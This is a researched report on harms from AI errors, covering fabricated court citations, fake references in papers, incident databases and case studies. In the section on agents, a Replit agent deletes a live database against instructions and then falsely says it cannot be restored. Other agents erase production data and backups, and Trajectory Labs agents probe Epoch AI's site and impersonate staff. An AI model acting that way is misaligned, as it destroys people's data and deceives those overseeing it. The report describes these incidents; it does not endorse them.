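Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Affable's lawyer to explain why she should not punish him. In his reply, which arrived a day late, he apologised for his false citations, compared himself to the scribes of the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal, and contrasted his behaviour with that of the lawyers in *Mata*. He also quoted a sentence that he attributed to the *Mata* decision, but it does not appear there and comes from a law firm's article about the case.

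He also promised to set up "database reconciliation procedures". Failla replied, "Most lawyers simply call this 'conducting legal research,'" and told him that using new technology did not excuse him from it. Three weeks later he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, another case that did not exist. He had meant a different *Himmelstein*, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter.

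Failla questioned him under oath on 22 August. He admitted that he could have checked the citations on Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he had not had time. When she asked why a quarter of the cases he cited did not exist, he corrected the figure to fourteen out of sixty.

Failla could punish the lawyer on her own initiative only if she found bad faith. It was enough that he knew his method was very likely to produce false citations and avoided finding out whether they were false, even if he did not know that each case was fake. She then weighed five factors, all of which counted against him: his intent, the harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected the errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them.

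On 5 February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. She left the amount of damages for later. Under American law, a client is generally bound by what its lawyer does, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

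The lawyer who found the errors asked for \$43,086.59 for his work on them. In October, Failla reduced his fees by 10%, largely because Affable's lawyer worked alone and had limited means, and awarded \$38,877.59 in fees and costs. She rejected the argument that the work had been unnecessary, reasoning that courts rely on opponents to report false citations. National Law Review notes that such awards may give lawyers a financial reason to check each other's filings.

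### Who bears the harm

The client bore the heaviest loss in *Flycatcher*, although it had written none of the citations. Judge Failla found that the court and the other parties had spent significant resources on the faulty filings. The award compensates one lawyer for some of the time spent, but the court and the people waiting for it to hear their cases receive no compensation.

In *Mata*, Castel recognised that the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions were also victims. He ordered the lawyers to write to each of them and to their own client.

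People who represent themselves have nobody else to blame or sue when their filings contain AI errors. In remarks quoted by Willison, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who analysed the American cases, called it a scandal that so many people who can't afford a lawyer have been let down by the free or cheap tools they depend on. They can lose an argument because of these errors. In one of Charlotin's January entries, a federal court in Michigan refused to consider a "Legal Analysis Report" that a plaintiff had produced with ChatGPT, because it contained fictitious citations and misstated the law.

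Fabricated citations pose a different danger when the person relying on AI represents the state. According to GSMinfo, the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, apologised to the High Court in the summer of 2026 after two invented cases appeared in extradition appeals. Such an error could harm the person facing extradition. Charlotin also lists a case from Andhra Pradesh, India, in which a judge used four fabricated cases.

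Some lawyers caught citing invented cases argue that most of their citations were accurate. In a New York appeal involving Deutsche Bank, the opening brief cited six nonexistent cases, according to the opinion published by the New York State courts. The total later reached 23, many of them filed after the lawyer knew about the problem. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The judges still fined him \$5,000 for the fabricated ones. A judge who finds one invented case has to check all the others, even at a 10% error rate that might be respectable on a benchmark of hard questions.

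### How courts have responded

Most penalties are mild. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) found that about 28% of the incidents in Charlotin's database had led to warnings and about 19% to fines. Most of the 51 fines in the United States were below \$5,000, though a few exceeded \$20,000. Legal Reader later reported that recorded penalties totalled more than \$1.15 million and that similar errors still led to very different consequences.

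Some judges have instead tried to make the error harder to repeat. In January 2026, a Georgia judge ordered a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every document he files, confirming that he has personally checked its citations. A Montana judge required a self-represented plaintiff to file paper copies of every authority he cites. In May, Florida's supreme court changed the state's court rules to require every filing to include a verification that its authorities exist and are cited accurately (UNC Law Library).

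Software can easily detect a case that appears in no database, or a citation that leads to a differently named case. Princeton CITP also lists subtler errors, such as a cited page that does not support the point and a quotation that differs from the original. Detecting these requires the text of the decision and, for the cited page, some understanding of the argument.

### An audit of 2.5 million papers

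Unlike court filings, scientific papers have no opposing lawyer trying to discredit their references. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet* in May 2026, therefore reported a five-step search for fabricated references that did not depend on complaints.

1. The team took 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They contained 125.6 million references.
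2. The team kept the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that belongs to one article in the main index of biomedical literature. The other 23% were mostly references to websites, books and reports.
3. Software looked up each number and compared the article it belongs to with the details that the citing paper gave. It flagged the references that did not match.
4. Further filters removed errors in reading the files. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then removed references that looked badly formatted but genuine, such as one that had shortened a long title about young people with intellectual disabilities.
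5. The team searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other large databases, Crossref and OpenAlex. If a title appeared in none of them, they classified it as fabricated. If the paper existed but had a different number, they recorded a reference error.

The system classified 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated, or about one in 24,000 of the references checked and one in 880 of the papers. Three reviewers then examined 500 entries without knowing how the system had classified them, and confirmed 91% of those it had called fabricated. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 4,046 are fabricated.

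The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. This rise is more worrying than the three-year average, which doesn't show it. In the first seven weeks of 2026, the share was one in 277.

### Tenfold or twelvefold?

By these figures, the share of affected papers grew about tenfold (2,828 ÷ 277 ≈ 10.2). But Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) and many other reports gave a twelvefold increase. The twelvefold figure comes from a different measure in the letter, a "fabrication rate" per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

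| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference, per 10,000 (calculated) | "Fabrication rate" per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.5 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 21.8 | — |
| Last quarter of 2025 | — | 51.3 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The rate in the last column must count fabricated references, not the papers containing them, because 56.9 in every 10,000 papers would be one in 176, not the one in 277 given for early 2026. The two columns are consistent if each affected paper had about 1.6 fabricated references on average. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* shows that the reported increase is measured only to 2025. By early 2026, the same measure had risen about fourteenfold.

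Fabricated references appear in more papers than before, and the affected papers contain more of them. In the worst example Topaz has described, 18 of a paper's 30 references were fake (HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*).

### Why the audit undercounts

The reviewers checked how many of the flagged references were fabricated. They did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, and the design suggests that it missed many.

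The main reason is the second step, which excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. An invented paper has no such number, so a reference to it can enter the audit only if a person or program attached one that belongs to another article or to none. Otherwise it is excluded along with the websites and books. The audit also leaves out papers that are not freely available, and the language model in the fourth step may have misclassified some fabrications as sloppy formatting.

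Topaz also led an audit of physics, chemistry, engineering, computer science and materials science, described in the Polish report *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026). The audit checked references that carried a DOI, the standard identifier for academic publications. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) scanned PubMed Central and three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

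| Scan | Papers | References checked | Fabricated or suspect references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine (Topaz and colleagues) | 2.47 million | 97.1 million | 4,046 since 2023 |
| Physical sciences, engineering and computing (Spider's Web) | 500,000 | 21.6 million | 1,135 since 2023 |
| PubMed Central and preprints (Yin) | 2.5 million | 111 million | 146,932 in 2025 alone (estimate) |

The first two scans both started from references with an identifier and found similar rates of one in 24,000 and one in 19,000. Yin's estimate for a single year, which Yin calls conservative, is 36 times the total that Topaz and colleagues found in biomedicine over more than three years. The preprints probably account for part of this gap, since no journal has reviewed them, and the identifier requirement may well account for much of the rest. An analysis by the journal *Nature* also suggested a larger problem,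 with tens of thousands of publications from 2025 possibly containing invalid references generated by AI, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026).

The trend is probably more reliable than the level, because a method that misses most fabrications can still show growth correctly if it misses about the same share each year. The second scan also found growth, though less of it, from 6.3 affected papers per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 in early 2026. Physics had the highest rate over the whole period, at 25.6 per 10,000, and chemistry the lowest, at 4.3. More than a third of the suspect references came from just 27 papers, each with at least five. A few very careless or dishonest authors can therefore noticeably change the number of fabricated references, though they have less effect on the number of affected papers.

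### Did AI write the fake references?

Topaz and colleagues name three possible sources of fabricated references: careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers. Their scan cannot show which of these produced a particular reference, because a nonexistent title looks the same whether a chatbot or a person invented it. The scan also doesn't allow a clean comparison with the period before chatbots, because its data begin in January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

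The evidence that AI caused the increase is therefore circumstantial but strong. Even if none of the fake references in 2023 came from AI, and their causes continued at the same rate, those causes would explain only 3.5 of the 36.1 affected papers per 10,000 in early 2026, or about 10%. The increase was steepest from mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, and Yin found that fabricated references were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose language showed signs of AI. Paper mills also use AI, so AI and fraud partly overlap as explanations.

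Yin found more fabrications among small teams and early-career researchers. The invented references also disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent. This fits how a model produces references, by combining names and titles that often occur in its training text. A well-known scientist may therefore gain citations for papers they never wrote.

Newer models may invent fewer sources. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports on another analysis covered by *Nature*, in which researchers tested 20 models released from 2024 to 2026 with prompts that had revealed 50 known weaknesses of language models. The newest models almost never attributed information to nonexistent sources. The researchers published these results in a blog post, without peer review. Topaz replied that fabricated references in papers have still increased since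 2023, probably because more people use AI and they do not always use the latest models.

Both can be right, partly because publication takes time. An author may have used a model from early 2025 to draft a paper that appeared in January 2026. The scans of papers also end in February or March 2026, before the number of new court cases began to fall. If the newest models have improved, later scans of papers should also show a decline in fabricated citations.

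### Real sources that do not say what the citation claims

A genuine reference can still mislead. The audit by Topaz and colleagues would pass a paper that cites a real trial as proof that a drug works, even if the trial found the opposite, because the title and number match. This is a serious objection to using fabricated references as the main measure of the damage, especially since distorted sources are harder to detect.

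Court records suggest that errors other than invented cases are common. In an analysis of 3,609 errors in American court cases, reported by Legal Reader, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are the easiest to catch, so the other kinds probably make up a larger share of the errors that nobody caught.

If new models name only real sources but still misreport some of them, counts of fabricated citations will fall faster than the harm does. Charlotin has recently warned that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond hallucinations (Keckley, 2026, *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*).

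Fabricated references are worth counting because an author who cites a nonexistent paper cannot have read it, which is a good reason to doubt the rest of the bibliography. In an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal, at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors, and some credited real scholars with articles they had not written (Retraction Watch, *'Give this paper a good review'*). A report on AI by the consultancy KPMG also contained hallucinations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*).

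### What happens to the papers

Journals have done much less than courts. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 papers his team had flagged remained in the literature without a correction, which means publishers had acted on only about 45. Yin found that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of invented references before publication.

Fake references can therefore spread. HealthDay quotes Topaz as saying that other papers already cite some of them, and that a doctor or an author of clinical guidelines has no way of knowing that the evidence does not exist. A reader could look up each reference, but few people do so for a paper that a journal has already reviewed. The fake *Varghese* decision circulated for a much shorter time because the two companies that control the main American case databases removed it within days, but nobody has comparable control over scientific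 papers.

Researchers have proposed that publishers automatically check bibliographies when a paper is submitted, according to Spider's Web. This is technically feasible, since the audits used software to check tens of millions of references. But an editor could not simply reject every paper that the software flags. Two experts reviewed 400 suspect references from the second scan and confirmed 85.8% as fictitious, so about one in seven might have been an ordinary mistake.

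### A register compared with a scan

A scan counts all the papers checked, so it can show that one in 277 was affected and that the share has grown. Charlotin's register can't provide such a rate for court filings. But the scan does not record why an author included a fabricated reference, whether a colleague had warned them, or whether any patient received worse treatment as a result. In *Flycatcher*, a judge questioned the lawyer under oath about how the errors had arisen, rejected most of his answers, and recorded the consequences. One such case is better evidence of how a fabrication causes harm than the scan's 4,046 unexplained references.

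The register's count also depends on how alert people are. If opposing lawyers start to check every citation, the register will grow even if lawyers make no more errors than before. A scan's result would not change, because its software checks every paper in the same way.

Researchers could scan court filings too. They would have to draw a large random sample and check every citation, including those that nobody challenged. If one filing in 1,000 contained an invented case, a random sample of 1,000 filings would have a 37% chance of containing none ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). A sample of 50,000 would be expected to include about 50 filings with invented cases, enough to estimate a rough rate and perhaps to make a first fair comparison between lawyers and people who represent themselves.

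## Incident databases and single case reports

Incident databases try to cover every kind of harm that involves AI, including robotaxi crashes, voice-cloning scams and invented references. They are much less complete than Charlotin's register, which covers one kind of error in one kind of document. By 16 November 2026, the numbering in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, had reached 1828. A week later, Charlotin's register listed 2,334 court cases.

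### How an event becomes a record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harmful event and a database entry:

1. The harm occurs and someone can detect it.
2. Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
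6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

If each of the six filters let through half of the events that reached it, only $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%, would end up in the database. Nobody knows the true shares, and they differ between kinds of harm. An incident in which a US chatbot's shocking output goes viral is very likely to be included.

Ordinary wrong answers often stay out of incident databases because the person affected doesn't notice the error or doesn't connect it to the AI. A saver who breaks a tax rule on a chatbot's advice, for example, may hear about it years later and blame the tax office. An invented court case is more likely to be recorded, because the opposing lawyer has a reason to look it up and a judge may describe it in a ruling.

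*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out five questions that AIID's editors use as the last filter. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the harm, meaning the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it? Was there real harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essential facts?

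In April 2026, for example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors. The filing is an incident under these rules, and a filing can qualify even if the lawyers later correct it. The editors normally exclude hallucinations that stay in testing or private drafting, so the same errors would not normally count if the firm had found them in a draft. The editors also usually exclude a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody relied on it.

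AIID records "publicly documented allegations" and does not determine whether they are true, which is why many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". An AIID entry is therefore weaker evidence than most entries in Charlotin's register, which rest on court decisions.

### Three databases

AIID belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit organisation. It relies on submissions from the public and on its editors' own research.

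The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, scans the news automatically instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events that involve AI. An event counts as an incident if AI led to harm and as a hazard if it could plausibly do so. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.

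MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort records from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by cause, type of risk and severity, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. The tracker collects no events of its own, so a trend that appears in both it and AIID has only one source.

| Database | Who decides what gets in | Latest total |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors | Incident number 1828 (16 November 2026) |
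| OECD monitor | Language models | About 19,438 incidents and hazards (late November 2026) |
| MIT tracker | AIID's editors; a model adds the labels | 1,600 incidents (November 2026) |

AIID's number is slightly too high as a count, because editors merge duplicate records and retire the spare numbers.

The share of incidents that come from error depends on how they are labelled. The AI Incident Database publishes a model's classifications of 988 incidents in MIT's categories. The model put 253 under "lack of capability or robustness" and 105 under "false or misleading information", together 36% of the total. The first group also includes failures of systems that don't produce text, such as self-driving cars, so the share involving false statements is smaller. The model labelled 57% of the incidents unintentional, but an older summary on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* listed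 51% as intentional.

These labels are rough. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers compared language models' labels with the final labels the experts agreed on, several models matched or exceeded that level. This is encouraging, but 0.31 is a low standard, and ten incidents are too few for a firm conclusion.

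The share of incidents that MIT's model attributes to lack of capability has fallen every year since 2021, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The share can fall even if errors cause more harm, because it also depends on how many other incidents there are. If errors rose from 50 to 75 a year while all incidents rose from 100 to 300, their share would fall from 50% to 25%. Incidents involving AI-generated video, voices and images have grown so much since 2022 that they now make up about half of the total.

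### What distorts the totals

Press attention affects which events enter an incident database and how large they look there. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AI Incident Database (AIID) had 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in October 2025, or about four per incident. Its record of *Mata v. Avianca* has 58 reports. Its record of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has four, although OpenAI's models were responsible. A researcher who counted reports instead of incidents would give *Mata* more than 14 times the weight of the break-in.

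As AI becomes routine, journalists may also lose interest in its ordinary failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this as a growing cause of under-reporting, which probably outweighs the extra reports generated by public interest in AI. The sources are mostly in English, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that large companies from English-speaking countries are over-represented.

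Editors' choices also affect which incidents a database includes. AIID added 148 records between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. The editor had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched back through the local press. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

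Atherton classed only 19 of the 148 records as failures in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal documents. Charlotin found 435 court cases for the second quarter of 2026 alone. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap is so wide that AIID must be missing most documented legal fabrications, even though these are among the easiest AI errors to find.

The OECD monitor has the opposite problem, since it can count one event more than once. It adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. A chatbot's false accusation, the lawsuit over it and the ruling two years later could therefore become three entries. In September 2026 the monitor had two entries, both dated 12 September, for the same call by AI executives to slow down development.

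The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also includes hazards, which are events that have not harmed anyone yet. Of 17 successive entries from 12 to 14 September, eight were hazards, such as a chief executive's warning that AI could take over the internet. None of the 17 was about a chatbot giving someone a false answer.

The OECD applies the distinction between incident and hazard inconsistently to evidence from audits. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Dangerous Medical Misinformation* (2026) treats published studies of chatbots' medical errors as harm that has already happened. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) classes a test of chatbots on false news claims as a hazard, because it describes no concrete harm. Neither kind of study shows that a particular person was hurt, so AIID's editors would normally classify both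 as "issues", their term for risks without a qualifying event.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined incidents involving children, points out that when harm builds up slowly, there is rarely a single event to report. One example would be the loss of skill that some of the Yale medical students feared.

Even a complete count would need a denominator. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that AI incidents in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If use of AI doubled each year over the same period, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by a quarter:

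$$\frac{1.5}{2} = 0.75.$$

Researchers can estimate use from figures such as the number of active users. They can also correct for delays, because an event may take months to reach the database. Without that correction, the latest months look safer than they were. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that counts for past years keep changing for the same reason.

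The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news events. This share measures what journalists write about, so a month of stories about chip sales and stock prices would lower it even if chatbots were no more accurate.

### A customer and a radio host

Individual cases can show what the totals can't, especially how a wrong output led to harm. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

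In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over an answer from its chatbot and ordered it to pay Moffatt C\$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer. The answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It also rejected what it took to be Air Canada's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

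The case clearly establishes the error, the customer's reliance on it and the resulting loss, but it is weak evidence about language models. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot may have been an older system that repeated badly written text.

In the Georgia defamation case against OpenAI, ChatGPT undoubtedly produced the false statement, but nobody relied on it. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's lawsuit, and its summary falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

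Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found no negligence or actual malice, and held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong. She also found that Walters could not recover damages. The ruling gives little guidance on cases in which a reader believes such an accusation and, for example, fires the person named in it.

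### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He then came to a US hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and over the next day he developed paranoia and hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital.

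A laboratory measurement confirmed the poisoning, but ChatGPT's part in it is much less certain. The doctors did not have the patient's conversation log, so they could not know what he had asked or what answers he had received. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the reply included bromide as a possible replacement for chloride. It also included a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

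Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, and the doctors thought the advice was probably about such a use. If so, the model may have correctly answered a vague question, and the patient misapplied the answer. The model did not ask a follow-up question, much as models in the trial by Bean and colleagues did not ask users about important symptoms. Determining which explanation is right would require the log, which only the patient and OpenAI could have supplied.

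### A government report and a football match

In 2025 the Australian government published a report on the computer system it uses to enforce welfare rules. The consultancy Deloitte had written the report for about A\$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte replaced the report in October, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

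The fabrication is easy to prove because anyone with a library catalogue can confirm that the cited works do not exist. Deloitte did not say that AI had caused the errors, though AI is the most likely explanation. The case is weakest as an example of harm. The department said that the recommendations had not changed, and there is no evidence that anyone lost a welfare payment because of a false reference. The known consequences are a partial refund, the work of correcting the report, and lost trust in a review of whether the government was treating people lawfully.

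A false output can also be one of many influences on a decision. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, advised by West Midlands Police, barred fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The police's intelligence material mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Chief Constable Craig Guildford first told Members of Parliament that the error came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying it had come from Microsoft's Copilot. He retired within days, after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

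Guildford's letter is good proof that the error came from Copilot, since it contradicted his own earlier evidence and damaged his position, but it does not prove that Copilot caused the ban. An official review found other inaccuracies and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a decision it already favoured. The police might well have recommended the same ban without the imaginary match. AIID includes the case, which Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 describes as reliance on erroneous Copilot output "in a decision related to" the ban. The wording is suitably cautious, but a reader who sees only the database's incident total can't tell this case from one in which AI clearly caused the harm.

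### Agents that delete data

An AI agent with access to a company's systems can cause damage even if no one believes what it says. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

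The deletion was a bad action, and the false report was a separate error, a hallucination about what the system could do. The report might have led a less persistent user to give up on data that still existed. Lemkin published screenshots as he worked, and Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and announced new safeguards, so two sides with different interests agree on the main facts. The lasting damage was small because the data was recovered.

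Atherton's later roundup lists four similar deletions reported for other agents. One agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS while working on a task in a test environment, and another erased the infrastructure and backups of DataTalks.Club, an online community. The other two reportedly deleted a user's whole drive and a folder with 15 years of family photographs. Four cases from several products are better evidence of a common weakness than one, but they can't show how often such deletions happen, because nobody has published how many tasks these agents completed without deleting anything.

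In the second half of 2026, agents also caused trouble for organisations that had not chosen to use them. In late October, agents run by Trajectory Labs, which tests the safety of AI models, tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch published its own account, reproduced in part by the AI Incident Database, and said that the first of three events had happened without its approval or prior notice. This first-hand account is a stronger source than a news summary, but Epoch did not name the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. The case is also more about agents going too far than about agents getting facts wrong.

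### A curated list of failures

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, collected 35 notable AI failures from 2025. The list excludes intentional misuse, such as scams and disinformation, as well as self-harm and AI-generated sexual images. These categories include several of the largest groups in AIID, so the list is closer than AIID to a collection of errors.

The collection is still mixed. Only about a third of the items are cases in which a system stated something false, such as a Google advertisement with an invented statistic about Gouda cheese and a newspaper's summer reading list with nonexistent books. Others are ugly or embarrassing but not false, including a McDonald's Christmas advertisement and a recruiter's message that contained a recipe for flan. A few are about people who fell for fake videos. Somebody may have made those videos to deceive, so the collection's exclusion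 of deliberate misuse is not strict.

The list omits Deloitte's report and Replit's deleted database, two of the year's best-documented failures. Readers can't use such a list to judge which failures are most common or most harmful, because an editor who wants variety and humour has good reason to prefer the flan recipe.

Short entries also lose important details. According to the list, ChatGPT reportedly encouraged a user to swap salt for sodium bromide, but the doctors could not establish that it did. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had murdered two of his children. The list describes this as a lawsuit by Holmen against OpenAI. The distinction matters because the complaint relied on the duty under European law to keep personal data accurate, so it did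 not require the proof of fault that Walters lacked.

### What one case can prove

A well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible and show how it happened. Lemkin's experience showed that a written instruction to make no changes does not guarantee that data will be protected, so a software company can separate test data from live data without waiting for a survey. Similarly, the doctors' report is a good reason for a chatbot to ask what a chemical is for before it suggests a substitute.

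A single case report can't show how often a harm occurs. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and the published case of bromide poisoning could be the only one, or there could be many others that no doctor connected to a chatbot. Ten more reports would not settle this, because doctors who have read about the first case are more likely to ask their patients about AI.

Cases are also a poor guide to what is typical, because people publish the unusual ones. The McKinsey respondents who reported harm from inaccurate AI output probably experienced much more ordinary incidents. Journalists won't write about each of these, but the combined losses may exceed those from all the famous cases.

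### Legal duties to report

Companies do not have to send anything to AIID, the OECD or MIT. Some laws require them to report AI incidents to the authorities, but these laws mainly cover severe harm.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, but the EU has postponed the main rules for these systems until at least December 2027.

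An ordinary error is covered only if its consequences are serious enough. If a chatbot's advice led to a similar poisoning in an EU country, the provider of the underlying model might have to report it. But the provider would first have to learn of the case and link it to its model, and the American patient's doctors could not fully establish such a link. A fake citation or a refused airline refund would normally not be serious enough to report.

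California's threshold is even higher. Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have had to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from "catastrophic" risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. None of the cases described here would qualify, so the public would still depend on customers sharing screenshots or researchers happening to check references to learn about such errors.

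## Why these failures are called stupidity rather than misuse or malice

The tribunal in *Moffatt* found Air Canada negligent, not dishonest, and Deloitte gained nothing from citing papers that do not exist. Because nobody seems to intend such harms, many writers blame the machine's incompetence, and some call it stupidity. The label also implies that making the system cleverer should reduce these failures.

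### Where the idea comes from

In April 2015 Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the campus newspaper that people were wrong to fear machines becoming smart enough to take over the world. The real problem, he said, was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", as his department reported in *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (UW CSE, 2015). He meant that computers already make many decisions for people. According to Financial Sense's *One Algorithm to Rule Them All*, he concluded that people would be better off if those computers were more intelligent.

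The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, warned of "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". People hand over control in small steps that each make sense. Nobody does long multiplication by hand when a calculator is faster, and a doctor who overrules a diagnostic system that is more reliable than any human may face a malpractice suit.

Most of Dennett's examples are systems that do their job better than people, so although smarter machines would solve Domingos's problem, they could increase the danger Dennett describes. People credit these machines with understanding they lack and lose the skills needed to notice a mistake.

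Domingos returned to the subject in a 2023 newspaper article. He wrote that he knew of no case in which excessively intelligent AI had caused damage, whereas the damage from AI that lacked intelligence was "immeasurable" (quoted in English in Pacheco Torgal, *Professor at the UWashington says that the biggest risk of artificial intelligence*). Nobody had built a superintelligent machine by then, so none could have caused damage, and the comparison can't show which danger is greater in the long run. Some agent incidents of 2026 are hard to classify as either stupidity or misuse, because the agents were skilled enough to break into other organisations' systems and nobody had told them to.

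In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* also argued that people should tackle "stupid" AI first. Others use the word for a different complaint. An opinion piece in OODA Loop's *Will A.I. Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* (2024) asked whether AI was "too stupid and unreliable to be useful". A useless product does limited damage because people stop using it. Domingos and Dennett worried about systems useful enough for people to depend on.

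Raji, Kumar and colleagues made an academic version of this argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), objecting that debates about AI ethics usually assume the products work. One of their examples is Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy after a Michigan computer system wrongly flagged him and more than 20,000 other people for unemployment fraud. They sort failures into four groups: impossible tasks, such as recognising a criminal by his face; faults in design or construction; faults that appear only after release; and false claims about what a product can do. The word "stupidity" describes only the machine, but Raji and colleagues also ask who chose the task, built the product and advertised it.

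### How risk classifications separate error from intent

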